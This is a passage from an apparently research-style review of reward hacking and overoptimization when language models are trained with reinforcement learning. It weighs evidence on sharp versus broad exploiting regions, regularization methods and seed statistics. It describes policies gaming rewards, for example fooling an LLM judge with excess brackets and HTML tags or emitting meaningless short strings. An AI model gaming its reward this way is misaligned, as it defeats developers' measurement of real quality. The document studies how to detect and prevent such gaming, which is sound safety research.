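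Varying the strength of gradient regularization gives better evidence of cause. In runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on TL;DR, stronger regularization lowered the reward-model loss, sometimes below its value at the start of training. Ackermann and colleagues didn't see this with a KL penalty or reference resets. However, the loss also depends on how easy the policy's responses are to tell apart, so part of the drop could come from a change in the response pairs.

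Reference resets improved the final policy in three of four models. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, as judged by the gold model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the win rate was 82.5 per cent without resets and 82.0 per cent with them.

Resets might help only because they weaken the KL penalty. Each round multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so k rounds with penalty strength β have the same optimum as a single round with β/k. The researchers tested this by using weaker penalties without resets and gradually reducing the penalty during training. The gradual reduction helped, but less than resets did.

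The study also compared runs with and without resets at about step 1,200, where this calculation predicts similar results. Proxy rewards were similar, but gold reward was much higher with resets. The training procedure can therefore affect which high-scoring policy a run reaches, even with the same reward model.

Resets made almost no difference to DPO on the same task. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks the policy could exploit. But policies overoptimize under DPO too, so sharp peaks in a separate reward model can't be the only cause of overoptimization.

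### A judge that the policy learned to fool

The clearest hacking occurred on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One condition used a rule to check the final answer, while the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge, which was given the correct answer and scored the policy's solution from 1 to 5. Both conditions also rewarded correct formatting. Without regularization, policies learned to raise the judge's score by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags.

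The table gives test accuracy after training. The ranges for the 0.5-billion-parameter policies are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
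| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems when trained on the judge's scores without regularization. With gradient regularization, it ended at 67.8 per cent, still 8 points below the result with the rule.

In the run with the smaller policy, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. This is consistent with the policy climbing a steep part of the reward surface, but a steep slope doesn't mean that the peak is narrow. Ackermann and colleagues plot the gradient norm for this run, while their 32-perturbation measurements come from the summarization run.

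A low gradient norm doesn't rule out hacking either. Under GRPO, a group whose responses all receive the same score contributes nothing to the gradient. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, policies trained from a second fine-tuning mixture ended with 98.8 per cent of their answers accepted and only 0.5 per cent correct. If acceptances were independent, about 91 per cent of groups of eight would then contain only accepted answers, so training would have almost stopped changing the policy.

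Gradient regularization also raised accuracy with the rule-based reward, which had no such loophole. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to less focus on the easy formatting reward, which they describe as a kind of hacking. Calling that focus hacking stretches the term, since the rule checked the answers correctly. Because accuracy rose even without the loophole, better accuracy under gradient regularization isn't by itself evidence that the method prevented an exploit.

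### What three seeds can show

Three seeds are enough to establish the main effect for the smaller policy. Gradient regularization raised its accuracy with the judge by 20 points, several times the standard deviation in either condition. The benefit of the KL penalty is much less certain, since a difference of 3.5 points could easily come from the choice of seeds.

The spread is harder to estimate from three runs. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 3.8 points is compatible with a true value from about 2 to 24 points. For the unregularized policies trained with the rule, the range is about 0.2 to 1.9 points. A gap this large between the two spreads would arise by chance in only about one in 80 comparisons, so policy seeds probably matter more with the hackable judge. With gradient regularization, the gap between 1.0 and 2.8 points could be due to chance.

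This adds to the evidence from Coste and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, who found little variation between policy seeds but mostly looked at policies that had not gone far past the peak. The spread may be larger here partly because the runs started hacking at different times.

Three seeds also provide little evidence about rare outcomes. The researchers report repeated seeds only for the smaller policy, so the larger policy's collapse to 1.9 per cent may be typical or unusually bad.

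Another experiment repeated much more of the pipeline. The researchers redid the supervised training, preference data, reward model and policy optimization three times for 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policies on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preferences and judged the results.

| Method | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 | Pipeline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
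| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Each method's results varied much more between pipelines, by 12 to 20 points. Resets ranked last in the first pipeline but best in the third, which had the most accurate reward model, so testing on a single pipeline could have given a misleading ranking of the methods. Because the researchers stopped each run early using its training win rate, these results don't show how much policies differ after heavy overoptimization.

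Some design choices have even less support because they were tested with only one seed each. The usual version of gradient regularization reached a win rate of 58.4 per cent at its best penalty strength. Sampling new responses for the second gradient is closer to the theory, but its best win rate was 53.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the lower rate to noisier gradients. So the method's success may depend on more than how well it penalizes the true gradient norm.

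### Studies that support the link

Evolution strategies are another way to avoid narrow peaks. The method makes many copies of a policy with random changes to their parameters, scores each copy and moves the policy towards the changes that scored well. It therefore favours regions with a high average reward, and a narrow peak adds little to that average.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies and GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies did not do this in four runs at each of two settings, even without a KL penalty. Their reward also varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

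Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked policy usually has no good policies near it in parameter space, but say this explanation still needs direct evidence. Their policies also tended to stay closer to the starting policy than GRPO's did, which could itself reduce hacking.

Kim and Sim's 2026 paper on image generation, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured the sharpness of the proxy reward by how far it dropped when a generated image was slightly altered. During training, greater sharpness correlated with lower scores from two other preference models (−0.80 and −0.67). Optimizing the lowest reward among nearby images reduced hacking, as did a similar method applied in parameter space. However, the correlations concern the reward's sharpness around an image, which can differ from its sharpness around the policy's parameters.

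The evidence about inputs is mixed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found larger high-reward regions around optimized adversarial text than around random text.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that gradient patterns can reveal reward hacking before it dominates a policy's responses. This finding supports using gradients as a warning sign, but the paper doesn't measure sharpness.

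### Studies that complicate it

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that methods that seek flat maxima delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. If exploits existed only at sharp maxima, these methods should have kept policies away from them permanently. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, then measured true reward without the loophole.

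| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The last method restricts updates to directions that the researchers found by training briefly on clean data. It kept true reward near its peak, but it used information about good behaviour that the other methods lacked.

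The loophole may lead to a maximum flat enough for gradient regularization and SAM to converge there, a possibility Ackermann and colleagues couldn't rule out. The penalties may also have been too weak, since Ackermann and colleagues had to tune theirs when they used reward models. This workshop paper is preliminary and doesn't report the spread between seeds, so it doesn't settle the question.

Some of the same researchers have reduced hacking without flattening the policy's maximum. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that hacking often comes from bad responses that the reward model wrongly scores above their group's average. They calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move each response to the other side of the average, then give less weight to responses where a small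 change would be enough. This method had higher win rates than the alternatives in most settings. Fragile reward-model judgements could therefore cause hacking whether or not the policy's maximum is sharp.

Sharp maxima also occur with rewards that check for correct answers. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and with a version that uses SAM. Adding random noise to the parameters increased training loss by an average of 0.443 for GRPO and 0.060 for the SAM version. Yet the policies had similar average accuracy on single attempts, at 15.6 and 15.2 per cent.

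The policies' performance differed mainly in the range of problems they could solve. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the GRPO policy solved 64.8 per cent and the SAM version 67.3 per cent. Kim, Lee and Yoon link sharpness to GRPO's tendency to concentrate on a few likely solutions, which can happen even when those solutions are correct. High sharpness alone therefore doesn't show that a policy has hacked its reward. A more direct test would be to train policies from the same starting model on a sound reward and a hackable one, with several seeds for each reward, and compare their sharpness at equal proxy reward.

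## What repeatable curves say about how broad the exploiting regions are

Training could lead every run to the same small region of exploiting policies, so such policies need not be plentiful even if every run ends at one. Most direct measurements of how much of parameter space a region fills concern ordinary models rather than exploiting ones.

### The case for breadth

Suppose five runs with different policy seeds all peak and then decline. If exploiting policies were isolated points that each run had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting, the chance of all five hitting one would be 1 in ten billion, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

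Noise in training is further evidence that the exploiting regions are broad. Each update depends on a random batch of responses, so it moves the policy slightly off the exact gradient's path. If the region were much narrower than these deviations, the policy would repeatedly leave it and lose proxy reward. Yet proxy reward often stays high for many updates after gold reward peaks and starts to fall. The region must therefore be wide enough for the policy to stay inside despite the noise, and runs that take different paths must all reach some part of it.

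On this view, exploiting policies fill much of the space that training can reach. Even if that is wrong, developers may be right to expect strong optimization to end at an exploiting policy.

### How much a few runs can establish

Let h be the chance that a new run hacks, with the starting policy, reward model and settings held fixed. The probability that k independent runs all hack is h^k. If all k runs do hack, the 95 per cent lower bound on h is 0.05^(1/k), the value at which h^k equals 5 per cent.

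| Runs, all of which hack | Lower bound on the chance of hacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Three runs that all end in hacking are enough to rule out a rare accident, but the true hacking rate could still be below 50 per cent. It would take 59 runs, all ending in hacking, to show that the rate is at least 95 per cent. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, all five seeds ended in hacking, which puts the lower bound on the hacking rate for that set-up at 55 per cent.

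The calculation depends on the number of independent runs, and many experiments have fewer of these than they appear to. If researchers train three policies against each of five reward models and all 15 hack, the formula gives 0.82. For a newly trained reward model, the safer figure is 0.55, because only five reward models were tested. All 15 policies probably also share one starting model, so adding seeds would not show what happens with a different one.

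Researchers also tend to study settings where the decline is easy to see, as Coste and colleagues did when they chose noisy labels. This makes sense for studying a failure, but a bound from such a setting doesn't apply to training in general.

### Many runs can end in a small region

Even if training almost always led to reward hacking, that would not show that exploiting policies fill much of policy space. Gradient training can lead policies from a wide area into a small region.

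In high dimensions, every run can end in a region far smaller than the one where the runs started. Suppose that runs start throughout a ball in 100 dimensions, and training halves each run's distance to a single point. Every run then ends in a ball with half the radius, which has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original volume, less than one part in 10³⁰. Language models have billions of parameters, so the chance of reaching a region is almost no guide to its volume.

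The argument from noise has a similar weakness. It shows that the region is wide in the directions the updates push the policy. Those directions come from the policy's own responses and their rewards, so they are far from a fair sample of all directions. The region could be wide along them and extremely thin along most others.

Work on ordinary fine-tuning shows that training from one model strongly favours particular directions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks with two methods. LoRA, a common method, adds a small trainable update to the weight matrices. Their own method, the shift adapter, adds one vector at each layer, the same for every input. Both methods raised average accuracy from 0.620 to about 0.745.

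The two independently trained adapters moved the models' internal states in directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A LoRA with random weights scored 0.06.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has an internal state with 1,536 dimensions. In a space of that size, fewer than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.64 with a given direction. Training found similar directions by two routes, which random search would essentially never do. Agreement between training runs is therefore compatible with a very small target. This doesn't measure how many good directions exist, because others might have worked equally well.

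The same study suggests why exploits might recur in runs from one starting model. Gröger and colleagues also trained models to answer in a given language, persona or format. When they kept only the part of LoRA's change that was the same for every input, the models retained 88 per cent of the improvement on these traits. If an exploit is a similar habit, such as writing lists, the same change applied to every prompt might be enough to produce it, and many runs could find it quickly. The study didn't test exploits, so this is a conjecture.

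A shared reward model is another common influence on the runs, since they all follow its errors. Retraining the reward model with a new seed removes only part of this influence, because reward models can share errors even when their pretraining seeds differ, as Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### One curve from many regions

Exploiting policies could also lie in many separate regions, since runs with different faults can produce the same curve. Many tiny regions could add up to a large share of all policies, or to almost none. Whether there is one broad region or many small ones matters to a developer, because with many, fixing one exploit would leave the others in place.

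Recording which exploit each run finds gives some information about how many exploits there are. If all exploits are equally likely and five runs find five different ones, there are at least six at the 95 per cent confidence level. Under the same assumption and at the same level, there are at most two if all five runs find the same one.

In the evidence so far, runs mostly find the same exploits, such as the longer summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. But some exploits are more likely than others, and in Lyu and colleagues' runs the first to take hold was one the starting policy already produced fairly often. Repetition of such an exploit reflects what the starting policy tends to produce more than the size of the exploiting region.

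### Speed and the KL axis

If many policies near the starting point exploited the reward model, we might expect training to reach one early. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence can't show whether this happens, because it omits how many updates each run took to reach a given divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' study, the two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps, so it took longer to reach the peak. The curves look alike when plotted against KL divergence but would not line up if plotted against training steps.

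Reward-model size has a similar effect. Coste and colleagues doubled their PPO runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps for 1.3-billion-parameter reward models because the policies changed more slowly. The difference between single reward models and ensembles was clearer in the longer runs. A run with a fixed number of steps might therefore stop before it reaches policies that exploit the reward model.

Speed isn't a measure of breadth either, since raising the learning rate makes a policy move faster without changing the landscape. But showing that two runs found exploits equally easily requires plots against both training steps and KL.

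### What best-of-n measures

A best-of-n curve measures how common exploiting responses are among those the starting model already produces. It provides no direct information about regions of parameter space, because best-of-n sampling doesn't train any weights.

Let q be the share of the starting model's responses that have a higher proxy reward than a given response, and let g(q) be the average gold reward at that rank. With a fine enough ranking, best-of-n gives an average gold reward of

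R(n) = ∫ n(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ g(q) dq

where q runs from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to n gives

R′(n) = ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ [1 + n log(1 − q)] g(q) dq

The bracket is positive for q below about 1/n and negative above it, and the positive and negative weights sum to zero. The slope therefore compares the gold rewards of the top 1/n of responses with those of responses further down. If the curve is falling at n = 1,000, the top 0.1 per cent have a lower weighted average gold reward than the responses below them. About 96 per cent of the weight on those lower responses falls between the top 0.1 and the top 0.6 per cent.

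With an assumption about the damage that each exploit does, a fall also limits how rare exploiting responses can be. Suppose that replacing an ordinary winner with an exploiting response costs at most 2 units of gold reward. If exploiting responses lower the average at n = 1,000 by 0.2, they must make up at least a tenth of the winners. They would need to be rarest if they outranked all other responses, in which case their share p among all responses satisfies

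1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.1

This gives a p of about 1 in 9,500. Exploiting responses would have to be more common if they lowered the true score less or didn't always get the highest reward-model score. The table shows how often best-of-n would return one at this minimum share.

| n | Winners that are exploiting responses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 65% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% |

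A reader who saw one sampled answer per prompt would almost never meet these responses, yet they dominate the right-hand end of the curve.

Similar arithmetic gives an upper limit when a curve does not fall. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, some curves had not turned down by 12,500 samples. If a drop of 0.1 would have been visible and each exploit lowered the score by 2 units, then fewer than 5 per cent of the winning responses were exploits. Exploits that outrank all other responses would then make up less than about 1 in 240,000 of the policy's answers. Exploits that rarely won could be more common.

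The other curves did turn down on answers from the same policy, so the number of exploiting responses depends on the reward model as well as the policy. The same answer can score highest under one reward model and too low to be selected under another.

Best-of-n results also roughly indicate how far a policy must move to always exploit the reward model. If a set of responses has probability p under the starting model, a policy that produces only those responses has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from that model. For p = 1 in 9,500, that is 9.2 nats, a distance PPO runs often exceed. So policies that always exploit can exist well within PPO's range. This doesn't show whether PPO finds them, or how precisely the weights must change to produce them.

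The breadth of the exploiting region among responses depends heavily on how one weights them. Qiu and colleagues rewarded answers only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. For the prompt "Name one primary color", a shortest correct answer is "Red", so any three-character string earns full reward. Of the 17,576 three-letter strings, ignoring capitals, only one is correct. Nearly every answer with full reward is therefore an exploit if all strings count equally, but exploits might be a negligible share if strings are weighted by how likely the starting model is to write them.

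### Why volume depends on how the network is written down

Parameter space has the same problem in a more severe form, because many different settings of the weights produce identical behaviour. Consider a tiny network that takes an input x and returns

b × max(0, ax)

with a greater than zero. Its output depends only on the product ab. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 therefore define the same function.

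Raising b by 0.05 changes the product from 1 to 1.05 when a = 1, and from 1 to 1.5 when a = 10. If reward falls with the square of the error in the product, it falls 100 times as far when a = 10. By this test, the network with a = 1 is at a flat maximum and the one with a = 10 is at a sharp maximum, although no user could tell them apart before the change.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved general versions of this for networks built from rectified linear units, the max(0, ·) function in the example. They wrote about minima of a loss, but the argument also applies to maxima of a reward. For any minimum with some curvature, they construct a network with the same behaviour and arbitrarily high curvature in its steepest direction. In deeper networks, they can make many directions steep at once.

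Volume is also an unreliable measure of how broad a region is. In the tiny network, the settings with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip between two curves. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but every tenfold extension of the range of a adds the same area, about 0.46, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a one-hidden-layer network of this kind, except trivial ones with all-zero layers, lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss stays nearly constant. Volume therefore can't show whether the exploiting region is larger than the honest one, because both volumes are infinite.

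Large language models have some of the same freedom, though they use other components. In a standard attention layer without bias terms, doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues also show that rewriting a model with new parameters that stretch one part of the space and shrink another can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one without changing what the model does.

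Measurements of breadth can still be useful for comparing policies that start from the same checkpoint and have the same parameterization. Researchers can apply the same random noise to each policy and compare the effects. The result applies to that noise and parameterization, and it might change if they trained LoRA matrices instead of the full weights. Ackermann and colleagues' sharpness measurements are relative in this way.

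Even a well-chosen measure of flatness may not separate good policies from bad ones. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks in supervised learning. In some settings flatness guaranteed good performance on new data, while in others some of the flattest networks performed badly. Training methods designed to find flat solutions sometimes found networks that generalized well even when other equally flat networks did not. By analogy, a method designed to find flat maxima could reduce reward hacking even if exploits are no sharper than policies that don't exploit the reward model.

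### Random changes to ordinary models

The most direct way to measure breadth is to change the weights at random and count how many of the resulting models have the property of interest. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did this for ordinary task performance. They define solution density as

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

where θ is the model's weights, s is its score on a task, m is a chosen margin and ε is random normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight.

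They applied 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Solution density rose with model size for every margin they report. Small models were near a local peak of performance, while large ones had many better models nearby. These better models were mostly specialists, since the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

The specialists loosely resemble exploiting policies. If a developer's proxy measured only arithmetic while the true goal also included chemistry, a change that helped arithmetic and hurt chemistry would raise the proxy and could lower true quality. Finding many specialists makes it more plausible that exploiting policies are also common near large models. But Gan and Isola measured performance on tasks and didn't look for policies that raise a learned reward while lowering gold reward.

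They also used random weight changes as a training method, keeping the best 50 of up to 5,000 models and combining their answers by vote. The method's success may not be further evidence of breadth, because Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without changing any weights in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They added a fixed random number to the model's score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, kept the versions that did best on a small test set and again took a vote.

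The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% |
| Random changes to all weights, then selection and voting | 91.7% |
| Random changes to output scores, then selection and voting | 90.7% |
| Ordinary random sampling, then voting | 92.1% |
| Average weights of the selected models | 68.4% |

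Voting over varied answers is enough to explain the gain on this task, so the method's success isn't evidence that many good models lie near the original, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule that out. On weaker models, selection also mattered because it removed unreliable versions before the vote.

One of their results resembles a small exploit. On a chemistry task, random changes to the output scores gave 42.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.4 per cent for changes to the weights. The higher figure came from choosing the most common reaction class more often. When every class counted equally, changing the output scores gave lower accuracy than changing the weights, at 26.7 per cent against 29.7. Blind search followed by selection can therefore find a shortcut in the measure without gradient training, though this search changed the output scores, not the weights.

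### Paths between policies

Researchers could test whether two exploiting policies belong to the same region by interpolating between them. They would train policies A and B from the same checkpoint with different seeds, then form

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B

for values of t from 0 to 1, and measure both proxy and gold reward at each. If the proxy stayed high and the gold stayed low along the whole line, the two policies would lie in one connected exploiting region. If the proxy reward dropped in the middle, the line would leave the region, although a curved path might still connect the ends.

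Such a path would show that the two policies are connected, but not that the region containing them is broad, since a long thin tube also connects its ends. No one appears to have published this test on pairs of exploiting policies.

The averaged model in Dufour and colleagues' table is a related measurement on ordinary models, but we can infer little from its low score about the space between the selected models. Random changes point in nearly unrelated directions, so averaging 50 of them mostly cancels them out. The averaged model is only about a seventh as far from the original as each of the 50 is, so it performs much like the original.

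*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* comes closer to testing exploiting policies, since strongly overoptimized runs did not recover even when each new round started from blended weights. The exploiting region might extend far enough back toward the starting policy to include the blend. However, each blend was followed by another round of training, so the policies could also have left the region and returned. Scoring the blended weights before further training would distinguish these two explanations.

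### Evolution strategies and exploiting policies

Evolution strategies test many nearby policies at once, so they show more about the volume of the exploiting regions than gradient training does. Each run in Qiu and colleagues' experiment scored 30,000 neighbouring policies, with 30 randomly changed copies of the policy in each of 1,000 updates.

If Qiu and colleagues are right that hacked policies rarely have high-scoring neighbours, the exploiting regions for this reward are narrow, even though gradient training can reach them.

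No hacking occurred in the eight runs, but eight are too few to show that it never occurs with evolution strategies. When none of k runs shows hacking, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of hacking in a run is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The bound is 0.53 for the four runs at one setting and, if the probability is the same across settings, 0.31 for all eight.

Qiu and colleagues excluded the hacked GRPO policies from their reported averages and standard deviations. The published spread for GRPO therefore covers only the runs that did not hack, and does not measure how much the hacked runs differed from one another.

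Policies trained with evolution strategies might also have avoided hacking because they stayed closer to the starting model. Their average KL divergence was 0.27 or 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO, so they might have stopped before reaching any exploiting region, whatever its width. To test which explanation is right, researchers could start evolution strategies from a policy that already hacks after GRPO training. The policy should drift out of the exploiting region if the region is narrow and stay if it is broad.

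### Estimating the volume itself

Volume estimates avoid the problem of infinite regions by fixing a probability distribution over the weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines a network's local volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights land in a region around that network. The region can contain networks with low loss on a data set or, under a stricter definition, only networks whose outputs stay within a small KL divergence of the trained network's outputs. The paper applies the stricter definition to a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, using a limit of 0.01 nats.

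That was an ordinary trained model, but the same method could compare an exploiting policy with an honest one that has the same proxy reward. If the exploiting policy had a much smaller local volume, exploits would be narrow under the weight distribution used. The choice of distribution would matter, because drawing weights as if for a new, untrained network measures something different from drawing them near the checkpoint where fine-tuning begins. Each estimate would also cover only the region around one policy, so the total share of exploiting policies would remain unknown.

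Gan and Isola's method could address the total size of the exploiting regions more directly if researchers scored each randomly changed model with both a proxy and a gold reward model. Choosing the model with the highest proxy reward out of N would apply best-of-n to policies instead of responses. If the chosen model's average gold reward fell as N grew, the top 1/N of nearby policies by proxy reward would be getting worse, by the same reasoning as for responses. This would give an overoptimization curve for parameter space, and the search would have no gradient to lead it into a narrow region.

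The main obstacle is the number of samples. If none of 1,000 random changes produced an exploiting policy, the share of changes that do so could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or so small that no feasible search would find one. Finding even a handful of exploiting policies among 1,000 random neighbours would be more informative, because it would show that the exploiting region is broad, which no number of repeated gradient runs can establish.
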